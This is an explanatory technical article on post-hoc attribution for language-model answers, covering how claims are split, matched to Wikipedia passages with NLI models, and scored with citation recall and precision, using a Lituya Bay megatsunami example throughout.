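# Post-hoc attribution: attaching sources to a language model's answer after it is written

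## What is post-hoc attribution?

Post-hoc attribution adds sources to a language model's answer after the model has written it. The model first answers a question without looking anything up. Separate software then splits the answer into claims, searches a collection of documents for a passage that supports each one, and cites the passages it finds. The method is part of a wider effort to make language models' answers checkable, because the models write true and invented statements equally fluently.

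Take the question "where did the world's largest recorded wave occur?", a real Google search that researchers use as a test question. A model might answer:

> The largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska. A landslide caused it in 1958.

The answer is right, but a reader who did not already know that has only the model's word for it. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, print two Wikipedia passages that bear on the same question. With those attached, the answer looks like this:

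| Claim | Attached passage |
|---|---|
| The largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska. | Wikipedia, "Tsunami": in 1958 a giant landslide in Lituya Bay caused the highest wave ever recorded, with a height of 524 metres. |
| A landslide caused it in 1958. | Wikipedia, "Megatsunami": in 1958 an earthquake dropped 90 million tonnes of rock and ice into the water at the head of Lituya Bay. |

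The wording of the answer has not changed, but the reader can now open the passage, check whether it supports the claim, and decide how far to trust Wikipedia on the subject. This benefit depends on the passages being the right ones. Ye and colleagues warn that a plausible but incorrect citation could make an unsupported statement more convincing.

### The basic concepts

A claim is one checkable statement in an answer. In practice, most researchers treat each sentence as a claim. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) do this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, except when the answer is a list, where they count each item as a claim. They note that some sentences, such as "I'm happy to help", don't need a source, but found that almost all the sentences models write need one.

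The corpus is the collection the software searches, and a passage is a short piece of it. For factual questions, Gao, Yen and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For broader "how" and "why" questions, they used 899 million passages from the web. They kept passages short partly because people can check 100 words more easily than a whole web page.

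The retriever is the search component. It takes a query, which may be the question, a claim or both, and ranks passages by how relevant they look. Some retrievers match words. Others turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers and compare those, so a passage can rank highly without sharing the query's words. With either method, a highly ranked passage can be relevant to a claim without supporting it.

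Parametric knowledge is what a model can state using only its trained weights, or parameters. An answer based only on this knowledge is called closed-book, as in a closed-book exam.

To check whether a relevant passage supports a claim, the software also needs a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies the relationship between a passage and a claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes three possible outcomes. The evidence can support the statement, contradict it, or contain too little information to settle the matter, and these outcomes are usually called entailment, contradiction and neutral. The "Tsunami" passage above entails the claim that the largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay and contradicts the claim that the wave was 150 metres high. A third Wikipedia passage that Ye and colleagues print describes the bay's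 history of megatsunamis and notes that the 1958 event was the first to yield sufficient data. It covers the right bay and the right event but is neutral on whether any larger wave has occurred elsewhere.

Citation software often needs only part of this. The NLI model that Gao, Yen and colleagues use returns 1 for entailment and 0 for everything else, so it does not distinguish contradiction from neutral. If software cites only passages that pass such a test, the reader cannot tell whether a missing citation means that the corpus contradicts the claim or merely that it has nothing on the subject.

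### Three orders of answering and citing

A system can write an answer and choose its sources in three different orders, and the order determines what is in the model's context as it writes.

In retrieve-then-read, the retriever first searches for passages relevant to the question, the system places the best ones in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found this order in 58% of the approaches that draw on external evidence. They also point out that retrieval alone does not produce citations, so the designer still has to add a mechanism that links the answer to the documents.

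A model can instead write the answer and the citations in one step. It often works from retrieved passages, in which case this approach overlaps with the previous one. In the standard set-up of Gao, Yen and colleagues, for example, the model receives a few numbered passages and an instruction to cite them as it writes. A model can also cite from memory alone. Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, trained PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to produce an answer and the address of a Wikipedia page without searching for the page. Models without such training have done badly at this. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution*, report a 2023 test of ChatGPT in which about half the answers were correct or partly correct, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

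In post-hoc attribution, a language model writes an answer first, and the system then searches for sources to attach to it. Bohnet and colleagues also built a system of this kind. They gave PaLM 64 sample questions with answers, then had it answer a new question without retrieving any documents. The system combined the question and answer into one query, retrieved 50 passages, and cited the highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. Including the answer in the query makes the search easier than in retrieve-then-read, but finding a suitable passage is harder because it must fit wording that is already fixed. Schreieder and colleagues found that 18% of the approaches they counted work in this order. Most of the rest cite documents that the user supplied in the prompt, and 4% let the model start searches partway through its answer.

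The terms are easy to confuse. Both surveys call retrieve-then-read "post-retrieval" and post-hoc attribution "post-generation", so two similar-sounding terms name opposite procedures. "Post-hoc" itself also has several meanings. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) calls a system post-hoc if it adds or checks citations in a second pass over a finished draft, whatever the model had read before drafting. Its recommendation of post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses therefore covers much more than closed-book answers. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) applies the word to models that answer with a long document in the prompt, with a retriever picking out the supporting paragraphs afterwards.

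Two papers broaden the term further. In *MegaMem* (2026), the model answers from retrieved documents, and a later step removes those that do not directly support the answer. That step cut the average number of listed documents from 5.00 to 2.31 without changing answer quality, but it cannot add a document the model had not seen. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for methods that trace an answer to its sources by examining the model's internal signals, such as attention patterns.

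If a model wrote its answer from a set of passages, a supporting passage is probably in that set, and the later step only has to find it. A closed-book answer, written without such passages, may have no support in the corpus, because the model may state something that is wrong or that the corpus does not contain. Even when support exists, the corpus may word it differently, which makes it harder to find. From here on, "post-hoc attribution" means this closed-book form unless the text says otherwise.

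### The standard: "according to the source"

Whether a source supports a claim sounds like a matter of common sense, but people who have to judge thousands of cases need a rule. The one in general use comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, who call it Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Let *s* be a sentence, *t* the time at which someone reads it, and *P* one or more parts of a corpus. The sentence meets the standard if two conditions hold:

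1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. A generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to *P*, *s*", taking *s* as uttered at time *t*.

Under condition 1, a claim with no citation fails, even if the corpus contains a source that fully supports it. Condition 2 refers to time to handle sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

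Rashkin and colleagues consider another sentence about the Beatles' guitarist: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source paragraph gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but doesn't state his age. A hearer who can subtract would still accept that, according to this paragraph, he was 25, so the sentence passes. The rule thus allows some inference, though how much is open to argument. One difficult case they list is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, with a source that gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three separately titled films. The sum is correct, but to accept the claim, the hearer must know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the theatrical versions.

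The rule also requires that the sentence make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" does not, because nobody can tell whether a source supports it without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. The judge first fills in the missing details from the surrounding text and then applies the test to the completed sentence. In the Lituya Bay answer, for example, the second claim, "A landslide caused it in 1958", becomes "A landslide caused the largest recorded wave in 1958". Post-hoc attribution often requires this step because software splits an answer into sentences and looks for a source for each.

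AIS is a standard for human judges. Bohnet and colleagues asked five trained raters whether each answer was interpretable and whether the source fully supported it, then took the majority judgment. A sentence with even one unsupported detail fails. An NLI model serves as an automatic substitute for these judges, using entailment as a proxy for "according to the source".

### Attribution is not truth

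The AIS test does not check whether the source is right. The Lituya Bay passages show why this matters. Suppose a model adds to its answer that the wave was 524 metres high. The "Tsunami" passage gives that height, so the claim is attributable. A careful system could even find a second reputable source, the World Meteorological Organization's *The tallest tsunami wave ever wasn't the deadliest* (2021), which describes a tsunami of 1,720 feet (524 metres) towering over the bay.

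According to Live Science's *What's the tallest wave ever recorded on Earth?*, 524 metres is the run-up height, meaning how far up the surrounding slopes the water flattened trees, not the height of the wave. Researchers who built a 1:675 model of the bay in a laboratory tank concluded in 2009 that the wave was about 150 metres tall. If they are right, the claim of a 524-metre wave is false even though it can be attributed to a source.

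Suppose the model had written that the wave was about 150 metres tall, and that the corpus held the "Tsunami" passage and the meteorologists' page but no account of the laboratory study. The claim would be true, but no passage would support it, and an NLI model would classify the available sources as contradicting it. A post-hoc system working as designed would attach a citation to the false figure and none to the true one. If the Live Science article were added to the corpus, the true claim would become attributable too.

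Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid absolute judgements of factuality and treat the quality of sources as a separate question, to be settled by other measures or by whoever chooses the corpus. Bohnet and colleagues defend this choice on practical grounds. They argue that deciding what is factual is very hard for all but the simplest questions, but that readers who can see a source can judge it for themselves. This division seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the choice of corpus and on readers actually opening the sources.

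### Where the method came from

The components of post-hoc attribution are older than current language models. *FEVER* (2018) introduced a large dataset of human-written claims to check against text, along with a pipeline that retrieved evidence and then tested it for textual entailment, also called NLI. The best version of the pipeline reached an accuracy of 31.87%.

Four years later, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, applied the same workflow to text written by language models, searching the web for evidence and editing the text where it disagreed with what they found. They describe the result as a retrieval-augmented model in which retrieval happens after generation. They avoid calling it fact-checking because a claim with a source may still be incorrect. The method was appealing because it could work on the output of any existing model without altering the model. Later in 2022,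 Bohnet and colleagues defined attributed question answering, a task where a system must return a short answer with a pointer to a supporting passage, and compared post-hoc systems directly with systems that order the steps differently.

In 2023 Gao, Yen and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that automatically scores longer answers and their citations. It included a simple post-hoc method, POSTCITE, which gives each sentence of a closed-book answer the passage that the retriever ranks closest to it. Ye and colleagues, who call this method POSTSEARCH, added POSTATTR, which retrieves several passages for each claim and uses an NLI model to choose among them. They used both methods as baselines for their own system. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) also used POSTCITE and POSTATTR as baselines. Much of the evidence on closed-book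 attribution therefore comes from experiments designed to test other methods against it.

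## How does the pipeline find and attach a source for each claim?

A full post-hoc system adds two steps to splitting the answer, searching and citing. Before searching, it rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. It then uses an NLI model to score the passages it finds before citing one. If no passage scores high enough, it leaves the claim uncited.

Suppose a model with no passages in its prompt gives a longer answer to the question about the world's largest recorded wave:

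> The largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska. In 1958, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake dropped 90 million tonnes of rock and ice into the bay. The wave reached 524 metres and was the first in the bay with sufficient data.

This answer is fictional, but the three passages available to support it are real Wikipedia passages that Ye and colleagues print. They are titled "Tsunami", "Megatsunami" and "1958 Lituya Bay earthquake and megatsunami". The answer's third sentence conflicts with the "Megatsunami" passage, which gives the earthquake's magnitude as 7.8.

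### Turning the answer into claims

Gao, Dai and colleagues split answers into sentences with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. They acknowledge that one sentence can hold several claims, but they point out that linguists have no agreed definition of a claim and that sentences are a simple unit other researchers can reproduce.

The fourth sentence of the example makes two claims, one about the wave's height and one about the data. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a small model for checking text against documents, gives a harder case. A language model wrote that some airlines argue weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. That sentence contains four facts, and the source article does not support one of them, because its expert agrees that the weather is beyond the airlines' control. A system that treats the sentence as one claim has to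 accept or reject all four facts together.

"Its magnitude was 6.8" has a different problem, because "its" is unclear out of context. Like a human judge applying AIS, the system must first fill in what "its" refers to, which researchers call decontextualisation. Gao, Dai and colleagues do this with a version of T5, a family of Google language models. The model takes the question, the whole answer and the sentence to rewrite. It outputs a rewritten sentence and a label for whether the rewrite succeeded, was unnecessary or was impossible.

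They also discard any rewrite that changes the sentence's length by more than four tokens (the word fragments that language models process). "The earthquake's magnitude was 6.8" would probably pass. "The magnitude of the 1958 Lituya Bay earthquake was 6.8" is a better search query, but it would be discarded because it adds six words to the original sentence.

Gao, Dai and colleagues apply this repair when they score answers, but a linking system needs it for the same reason. Ye and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe POSTATTR, so some of its claims may still have contained pronouns when it searched for sources.

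### Finding candidate passages

The system next needs a query for each claim, and it can often use the claim itself. The choice of query can matter a lot, as an example from Ye and colleagues shows. Their system, AGREE, trains a language model to cite passages as it writes and to list the sentences it could not support. When AGREE searched with the question about the largest wave, it found the passage on the 1958 earthquake, which does not establish that the wave was the largest. It then searched with the unsupported sentence and found the "Tsunami" and "Megatsunami" passages.

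Gao, Dai and colleagues use a more elaborate method, in which a language model writes questions about the text. For a short text about the nasal cycle, in which airflow alternates between the nostrils, the model writes questions about whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. They sample three sets of questions and pool them so that the searches cover more of the text's details. For each question, the system takes five web pages from Google, cuts them into overlapping four-sentence snippets, and keeps the snippet that a relevance model ranks highest.

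When the corpus is fixed, a retriever finds the source for each claim. Ye and colleagues use GTR, which compares texts as lists of numbers, called vectors. The software can compute the passage vectors once and reuse them for every claim, which makes searching 21 million Wikipedia passages practical. Gao, Yen and colleagues found retrievers of this type too slow and resource-intensive for their 899 million web passages, so they used BM25, a word-matching formula.

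Of the two standard post-hoc baselines, POSTATTR retrieves *k* passages from the corpus for each claim, while POSTCITE retrieves 100 passages once, for the question, and chooses among those for every sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues restrict another of their methods in the same way as POSTCITE, reasoning that a short query may leave out context that the question supplies. In both designs, a passage that isn't retrieved can't be cited, however well it supports the claim.

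### The linking rule

Ye and colleagues state the rule for choosing among the candidates compactly. Let *sᵢ* be the *i*-th claim, let φ(*d*, *sᵢ*) be the NLI model's score, from 0 to 1, for whether passage *d* entails it, and let τ be the threshold.

1. Let *eᵢ* be the passage *d* for which φ(*d*, *sᵢ*) is highest.
2. If φ(*eᵢ*, *sᵢ*) > τ, cite *eᵢ* for the claim. Otherwise, cite nothing.

The NLI model scores only a few retrieved passages for each claim, although *d* formally ranges over the whole corpus. Scoring all 21 million passages would require running the model on each one again for every new claim.

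Ye and colleagues wrote this rule to build AGREE's training data from answers that a model had written with five passages in its prompt. They cited a passage only if it scored above 0.7, a threshold they chose to make the citations more precise. They treated 0.5 as the boundary for entailment and listed a sentence as unsupported only if no passage scored above that. A sentence whose best passage scored 0.6 therefore got no citation but was not listed as unsupported.

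POSTATTR uses the first line of the rule, but Ye and colleagues state no threshold for it, and their results suggest that it had none. They tested it with two language models on five datasets, and its citation recall and citation precision were identical in all ten cases, as one would expect if every claim received exactly one citation. If POSTATTR had left its weakest claims uncited, precision would normally have been higher than recall.

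A threshold withholds some good citations along with the bad ones. In *Trust but Verify*, Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested several NLI models that label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and changed any verdict below the threshold to the third label. On claims from the FEVER dataset, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced one model's accuracy from 0.47 to 0.45 and another's from 0.38 to 0.31. Precision stayed high, but recall fell. The tests used evidence supplied with the dataset, so search failures can't explain these drops. The same increase lowered one model's accuracy much more than the other's, which suggests tuning the threshold separately for each NLI model.

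### Similarity and entailment

POSTCITE has no NLI model, so it works only when the most similar passage is also the one that supports the claim. The Lituya Bay answer shows how these can be different passages.

The claim that the earthquake's magnitude was 6.8 shares its subject and most of its content with the passage that gives 7.8, so a retriever should rank that passage highly. This ranking is correct because the passage is the best place to check the claim, but the passage doesn't entail the claim, since one digit differs. GTR converts the passage and the claim into vectors separately, so small details can get lost before the two are compared. An NLI model takes both texts as a single input and can compare the two numbers directly.

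Entailment also has a direction, whereas two sentences are equally similar in either order. "In 1958 a giant landslide in Lituya Bay caused the highest wave ever recorded" entails "a landslide struck Lituya Bay in 1958", but the second does not entail the first.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* suggests how much accuracy a system loses by using only the top-ranked result. For each of 166 scientific claims, a retriever ranked the sentences of a single source abstract. For 56% of the claims, the top-ranked sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence, and for 94%, at least one such sentence was in the top five. When an NLI model judged only the top-ranked sentence, it scored 0.57 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the possible verdicts, where 1 is perfect. Combining its judgements of all five sentences raised the score to 0.72.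 The task was easier than searching Wikipedia because the right document was already known, but the result supports POSTATTR's approach of retrieving several candidates by similarity and then choosing among them by entailment.

### The example, claim by claim

The table compares three methods on the Lituya Bay answer: POSTCITE, POSTATTR without a threshold, and the full linking rule with a threshold of 0.5. The NLI scores and the retriever's rankings are illustrative, not the output of a real run. In the table, "Lituya Bay" stands for the passage titled "1958 Lituya Bay earthquake and megatsunami".

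| Claim | Highest NLI score | POSTCITE cites | POSTATTR cites | Full rule cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The largest recorded wave occurred in Lituya Bay, Alaska. | 0.94 ("Tsunami") | "Lituya Bay" | "Tsunami" | "Tsunami" |
| 2. In 1958, an earthquake dropped 90 million tonnes of rock and ice into the bay. | 0.91 ("Megatsunami") | "Megatsunami" | "Megatsunami" | "Megatsunami" |
| 3. The earthquake's magnitude was 6.8. | 0.04 ("Megatsunami") | "Megatsunami" | "Megatsunami" | Nothing |
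| 4. The wave reached 524 metres and was the bay's first with sufficient data. | 0.31 ("Tsunami") | "Lituya Bay" | "Tsunami" | Nothing |

For claim 1, POSTCITE picks a passage about the right bay and event, but the passage mentions no record. The NLI model corrects this by selecting the "Tsunami" passage instead, which describes the highest wave ever recorded. Claim 2 is easy for all three methods because the "Megatsunami" passage is the most similar to the claim and also entails it.

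The threshold matters for claim 3. The NLI model gives every passage a very low score, but without a threshold POSTATTR must still cite the highest-scoring one. This is the same passage that POSTCITE attaches, and a reader who opens it will find that it contradicts the claim. The full rule leaves the claim uncited. This is better than a false citation, although the system has found the correct figure and cannot give it to the reader.

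Claim 4 also goes uncited under the full rule, even though the corpus supports all of it. The "Tsunami" passage gives the height and the "Lituya Bay" passage covers the data, but the rule scores passages one at a time and neither is enough alone. An NLI model given both passages joined could recognise the support. *MiniCheck* also assumes that one document is enough to support each claim. It reports that joining documents would remove this limit but was not necessary in any of the datasets studied. The assumption may hold less often for a closed-book answer, because nothing limited each sentence to what one 100-word passage covers.

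### TRUE and its successors

In the first generation of these systems, the NLI model was usually TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google released in 2022. It is a version of T5 trained on six datasets that cover ordinary NLI, fact verification and paraphrase detection. One of them, PAWS, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, which can help the model learn to distinguish entailment from similarity.

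Ye and colleagues chose TRUE because they considered it the best model available for judging whether a passage supports a claim. TRUE outputs only "1" or "0", so Gao, Dai and colleagues use the probability it assigns to "1" as a graded score. Gao, Yen and colleagues put the article's title in front of each passage, which helps when a passage from the middle of an article doesn't include the subject's name.

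By 2024, smaller models could do the same job. The best *MiniCheck* model has 770 million parameters, about a fourteenth of TRUE's size. Its developers trained it partly on artificial documents that support a fact only when two sentences are combined. On a benchmark of ten datasets, it matched the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at a 400th of the cost.

Systems from 2025 and 2026 use different kinds of models to check claims against sources. Some still use dedicated NLI models. Rawte and colleagues use versions of DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BART, all much smaller than TRUE, and *EvidenceRL* (2026) scores each pair of evidence and claim using an NLI model with fixed weights. Other systems use a general-purpose language model. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) uses the term "industry-standard" for a pipeline in which a powerful language model extracts the claims and checks each against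 its citations. Saxena and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, for seven of the eight citation methods they compared.

The similarity-only approach is also still used, at least as a baseline. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has a language model answer first, then uses BM25 and a small similarity model to match sentences from the answer to sentences in the documents. The description includes no entailment check, so the procedure closely resembles POSTCITE.

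A general-purpose model can consider several passages at once, which would help with claim 4. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) prompts the model to accept a claim only if the cited passages establish all of it, and lets it cite several passages that do so jointly. The prompt also includes separate verdicts for refuted claims and for conflicting evidence. A post-hoc system with such a judge could tell the reader that the corpus contradicts claim 3, whereas the linking rule would only leave the claim without a source.

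It is less clear that general-purpose models are better at judging a single passage. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, an NLI model scored a macro-F1 of only 0.32 on the full benchmark of 2,035 claims, while the language model Qwen3 8B scored 0.79 with the same five sentences per claim. But the formula that combined the NLI scores put the NLI model at a disadvantage. It ignored neutral scores, so the shares for support and contradiction always added up to 1. It returned "not enough evidence" only if both shares were below 0.52, which required them to be almost equal, yet this was the right verdict for half the claims. The researchers had tuned the formula on a set with no "not enough evidence" claims.

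*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, in which a DeBERTa NLI model and a prompted language model each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 pairs of claims and evidence. The sample is too small to rule out a real difference, but the result gives no reason to think that NLI models, the older type, are obsolete for this step.

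### What the checks cost

Post-hoc attribution moves most of the computing from writing the answer to checking it. Ye and colleagues counted the tokens that each method processed for an average question:

| Method | Language-model tokens | NLI tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with passages and worked examples | 2,800 | None |
| POSTATTR | 360 | 3,520 |
| AGREE, one pass | 1,210 | None |
| AGREE, with repeated searches | 4,840 | None |

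POSTATTR uses few language-model tokens because its prompt contains no passages. But it processes 3,880 tokens in total when the NLI model's tokens are included, more than prompting with passages does. Which method uses less compute depends on the models, since larger models use more compute per token. Moving the work to an NLI model with 11 billion parameters could save a lot of compute if the language model is very large, but it would save much less with Llama 2 13B, one of the two language models that Ye and colleagues tested.

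The NLI total is high because the system checks every claim against every passage retrieved for it. With *n* claims and *k* passages per claim, it makes *n* × *k* checks, and each one processes a whole passage along with the claim. The Lituya Bay example has four claims and three passages per claim, so it needs 12 checks. With five passages per claim, it would need 20. If a passage and a claim together total about 175 tokens, 20 checks process about 3,500 tokens, close to the figure for POSTATTR. The system can't process a passage once and reuse the result, as a retriever does, because the NLI score depends on both texts.

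Splitting sentences into smaller claims quickly increases the number of checks. *MiniCheck* gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which contain 26 to 41 facts each. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

POSTCITE avoids this computation by making no NLI checks. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which checks citations that a system has already supplied, makes fewer checks by joining the evidence cited for a claim into one text. A claim with no evidence counts as unsupported without a check.

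A general-purpose model that takes all *k* passages in one prompt also needs one call per claim instead of *k*. This reduces tokens less than calls, because every passage still has to go into the prompt, and repeating the prompt can cancel out the reduction in tokens. One set-up in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* sends the prompt five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and takes a vote.

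## What do citation recall and citation precision measure?

Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that are fully supported by the passages they cite, so low recall means that many claims lack an adequate source. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that help to support their claims. When it is low, readers who open the citations will often find nothing that backs up the text. Most published results on post-hoc attribution use the definitions that Gao, Yen and colleagues gave for ALCE.

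### The ALCE definitions

Let *sᵢ* be a claim and *Cᵢ* the set of passages the system cites for it. The function φ(text, claim) is 1 if the NLI model classifies the text as entailing the claim and 0 otherwise.

1. The claim has recall 1 if *Cᵢ* contains at least one passage and φ(all of *Cᵢ* joined together, *sᵢ*) = 1. Otherwise it has recall 0.
2. A citation *c* in *Cᵢ* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *sᵢ*) = 0 and φ(the rest of *Cᵢ* joined together, *sᵢ*) = 1. In other words, the passage does not entail the claim alone, and the other passages still entail it without that one.
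3. A citation has precision 1 if its claim has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it has precision 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average over its claims, and its citation precision is the average over its citations.

These rules allow some redundancy. If two passages each entail a claim, both citations have precision 1. Gao, Yen and colleagues allowed this because writers often cite several sources to add credibility, and readers may want more than one source for a critical claim such as medical advice.

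Neither measure depends on whether the answer is useful. To show this, Gao, Yen and colleagues scored a system that returned the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage as its answer and cited that passage. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but it gave only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore also scores correctness and fluency.

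### Scoring the Lituya Bay answer

In the Lituya Bay answer, claims 1 and 2 are each entailed by a single passage, claim 3 by none, and claim 4 only by the "Tsunami" and "Lituya Bay" passages together.

| Method | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSTCITE | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| POSTATTR without a threshold | 4 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Full rule with a threshold | 2 | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| Full rule, allowing two citations for claim 4 | 4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

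The threshold leaves recall unchanged, because a claim scores 0 whether its citation is bad or missing. It raises precision by removing two citations that would have misled the reader.

Claim 4 has two citations and a recall of 1. Neither passage entails the claim alone, but removing either one would leave the claim unsupported, so neither citation is irrelevant. A recall of 3/4 is the highest any system could achieve with these passages, because claim 3 is false and they contradict it. In post-hoc attribution, recall therefore depends on the answer and the corpus as well as on the software that links them.

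The rule for irrelevance can mark useful citations as irrelevant when citations overlap. Suppose the system also cited the World Meteorological Organization's page for claim 4, which also gives the 524-metre height. That page alone does not entail the whole claim, and the other two passages entail it without the page, so the page counts as irrelevant. The "Tsunami" passage now counts as irrelevant too, because the new page can replace it. The claim's citation precision is therefore 1/3, although each of the three citations supports part of the claim.

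Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalises partial support. They prompted ChatGPT to recognise partial support, but it performed poorly.

### Why the two scores are often identical

If every claim has exactly one citation, recall and precision must be equal. Let *c* be the only passage cited for claim *s*. If *c* entails *s*, the claim has recall 1 and the citation has precision 1. If not, both are 0. There are as many citations as claims, so the two averages are the same.

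This explains why recall and precision are identical in some published tables. For closed-book ChatGPT with POSTCITE, Gao, Yen and colleagues report 26.7 for both on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, and 15.5 for both on ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. The second number in each pair adds no information. Ye and colleagues report one unequal pair for the same method, 29.7 and 28.7, among ten results. Either it is a misprint or some claims in that run did not have exactly one citation.

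A similar calculation covers systems that leave some claims uncited. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, and the system cites one passage for each of *m* of them. The number of supported claims is *n* × recall, and it is also *m* × precision, so:

recall = precision × (*m* / *n*)

For the full rule on the Lituya Bay answer, this gives 2/4 = 2/2 × 2/4. The formula lets readers use a system's two scores to work out how often it cites anything. A cautious system can look good on precision alone, since it scores 100% if it attaches a source to one easy claim and ignores the rest.

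The same relationship appears in results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards institute NIST. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 45 submissions. The judges checked only the first passage cited for each sentence. The submission with the highest precision scored 0.793 for both precision and recall. Another scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall, which implies that it cited a source for about 64% of its sentences.

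TREC's versions of the measures give a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Under this scheme, POSTATTR without a threshold would score 2.5/4 instead of 2/4 on the Lituya Bay answer, because the passage it cites for claim 4 supports only the height.

### Do the automatic grades match human judgement?

Gao, Yen and colleagues hired people to judge citations in a random sample of answers, and compared their judgments with the output of TRUE, the NLI model that ALCE uses for grading. The automatic grades matched the human judgments 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

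ALCE's automatic evaluation was weakest at recognizing partial support. The human judges counted a citation as precise if its claim was fully supported and the cited passage supported at least part of it, but TRUE cannot detect partial support. The human judges accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant. This problem can lower the precision of systems that cite several passages per claim. It does not affect systems that cite only one, because their precision equals their recall, so it can distort comparisons between the two kinds of system.

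The averages were much closer than the individual verdicts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out:

| Citation recall (%) | ASQA, people | ASQA, automatic | ELI5, people | ELI5, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 79.3 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

The measures are therefore better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether a particular citation is sound. All three systems in this test had passages in their prompts as they wrote. The grades may be more or less accurate for closed-book answers, which are written without the passages.

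The difficulty remains with newer graders. For TREC 2024, human judges and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled thousands of pairs of sentences and passages as showing full, partial or no support. When the judges couldn't see GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time. GPT-4o chose "partial support" far more often than the judges, who chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o. Even so, the two ranked the submissions similarly. Agreement rose to 72% when the judges saw GPT-4o's label first, but some of the increase may come from judges deferring to it.

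*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports closer agreement between human graders and the open model Qwen3-80B. The researchers graded 200 statements themselves and agreed with the model on 81% of citation F1 scores. Citation F1 combines recall and precision into one number. Kappa was 0.706, which is not directly comparable with ALCE's figures because the measure is different.

Human judges also make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge re-examine 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the original judge disagreed. In the from-scratch group, the new judge sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31%. Some of the original judges missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, while others appeared to rely on their own knowledge of the topic. So if the NLI model's accuracy against human labels is 85%, it was not necessarily wrong in the other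 15% of cases.

Another problem is that people want more from a citation than support for the claim. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had annotators rate citations from 1 to 5, considering redundancy, credibility and whether a better source was available. One of their examples is a film script cited for the concept of inertia. The script may entail the claim, which is enough for full recall, but a physics book would be a better source.

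Across 1,000 answers, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.223 with ALCE-style recall and 0.170 with precision, where 1 is a perfect match. A different recall measure, which used GPT-4o as the grader, reached 0.526. Xu and colleagues' own measure, designed around the same criteria as the ratings, reached 0.668. The ALCE-style correlations thus seem to be low both because the NLI model was weak and because its task was narrow.

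Their alternative is hard to apply to post-hoc attribution. It excludes statements that come only from the model's parametric knowledge, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could support them. In a closed-book answer, this would remove many of the unsupported claims that recall is supposed to count.

### Linking and grading with the same model

The automatic scores become much less informative if the NLI model that chose the citations also grades them. Suppose a system cites a passage only if its NLI score is above τ, and the evaluator uses the same model with the same inputs and counts any score above τ as entailment. Every citation has already passed the evaluator's test, so precision is always 100%. With one citation per claim, recall is the share of claims that have a citation.

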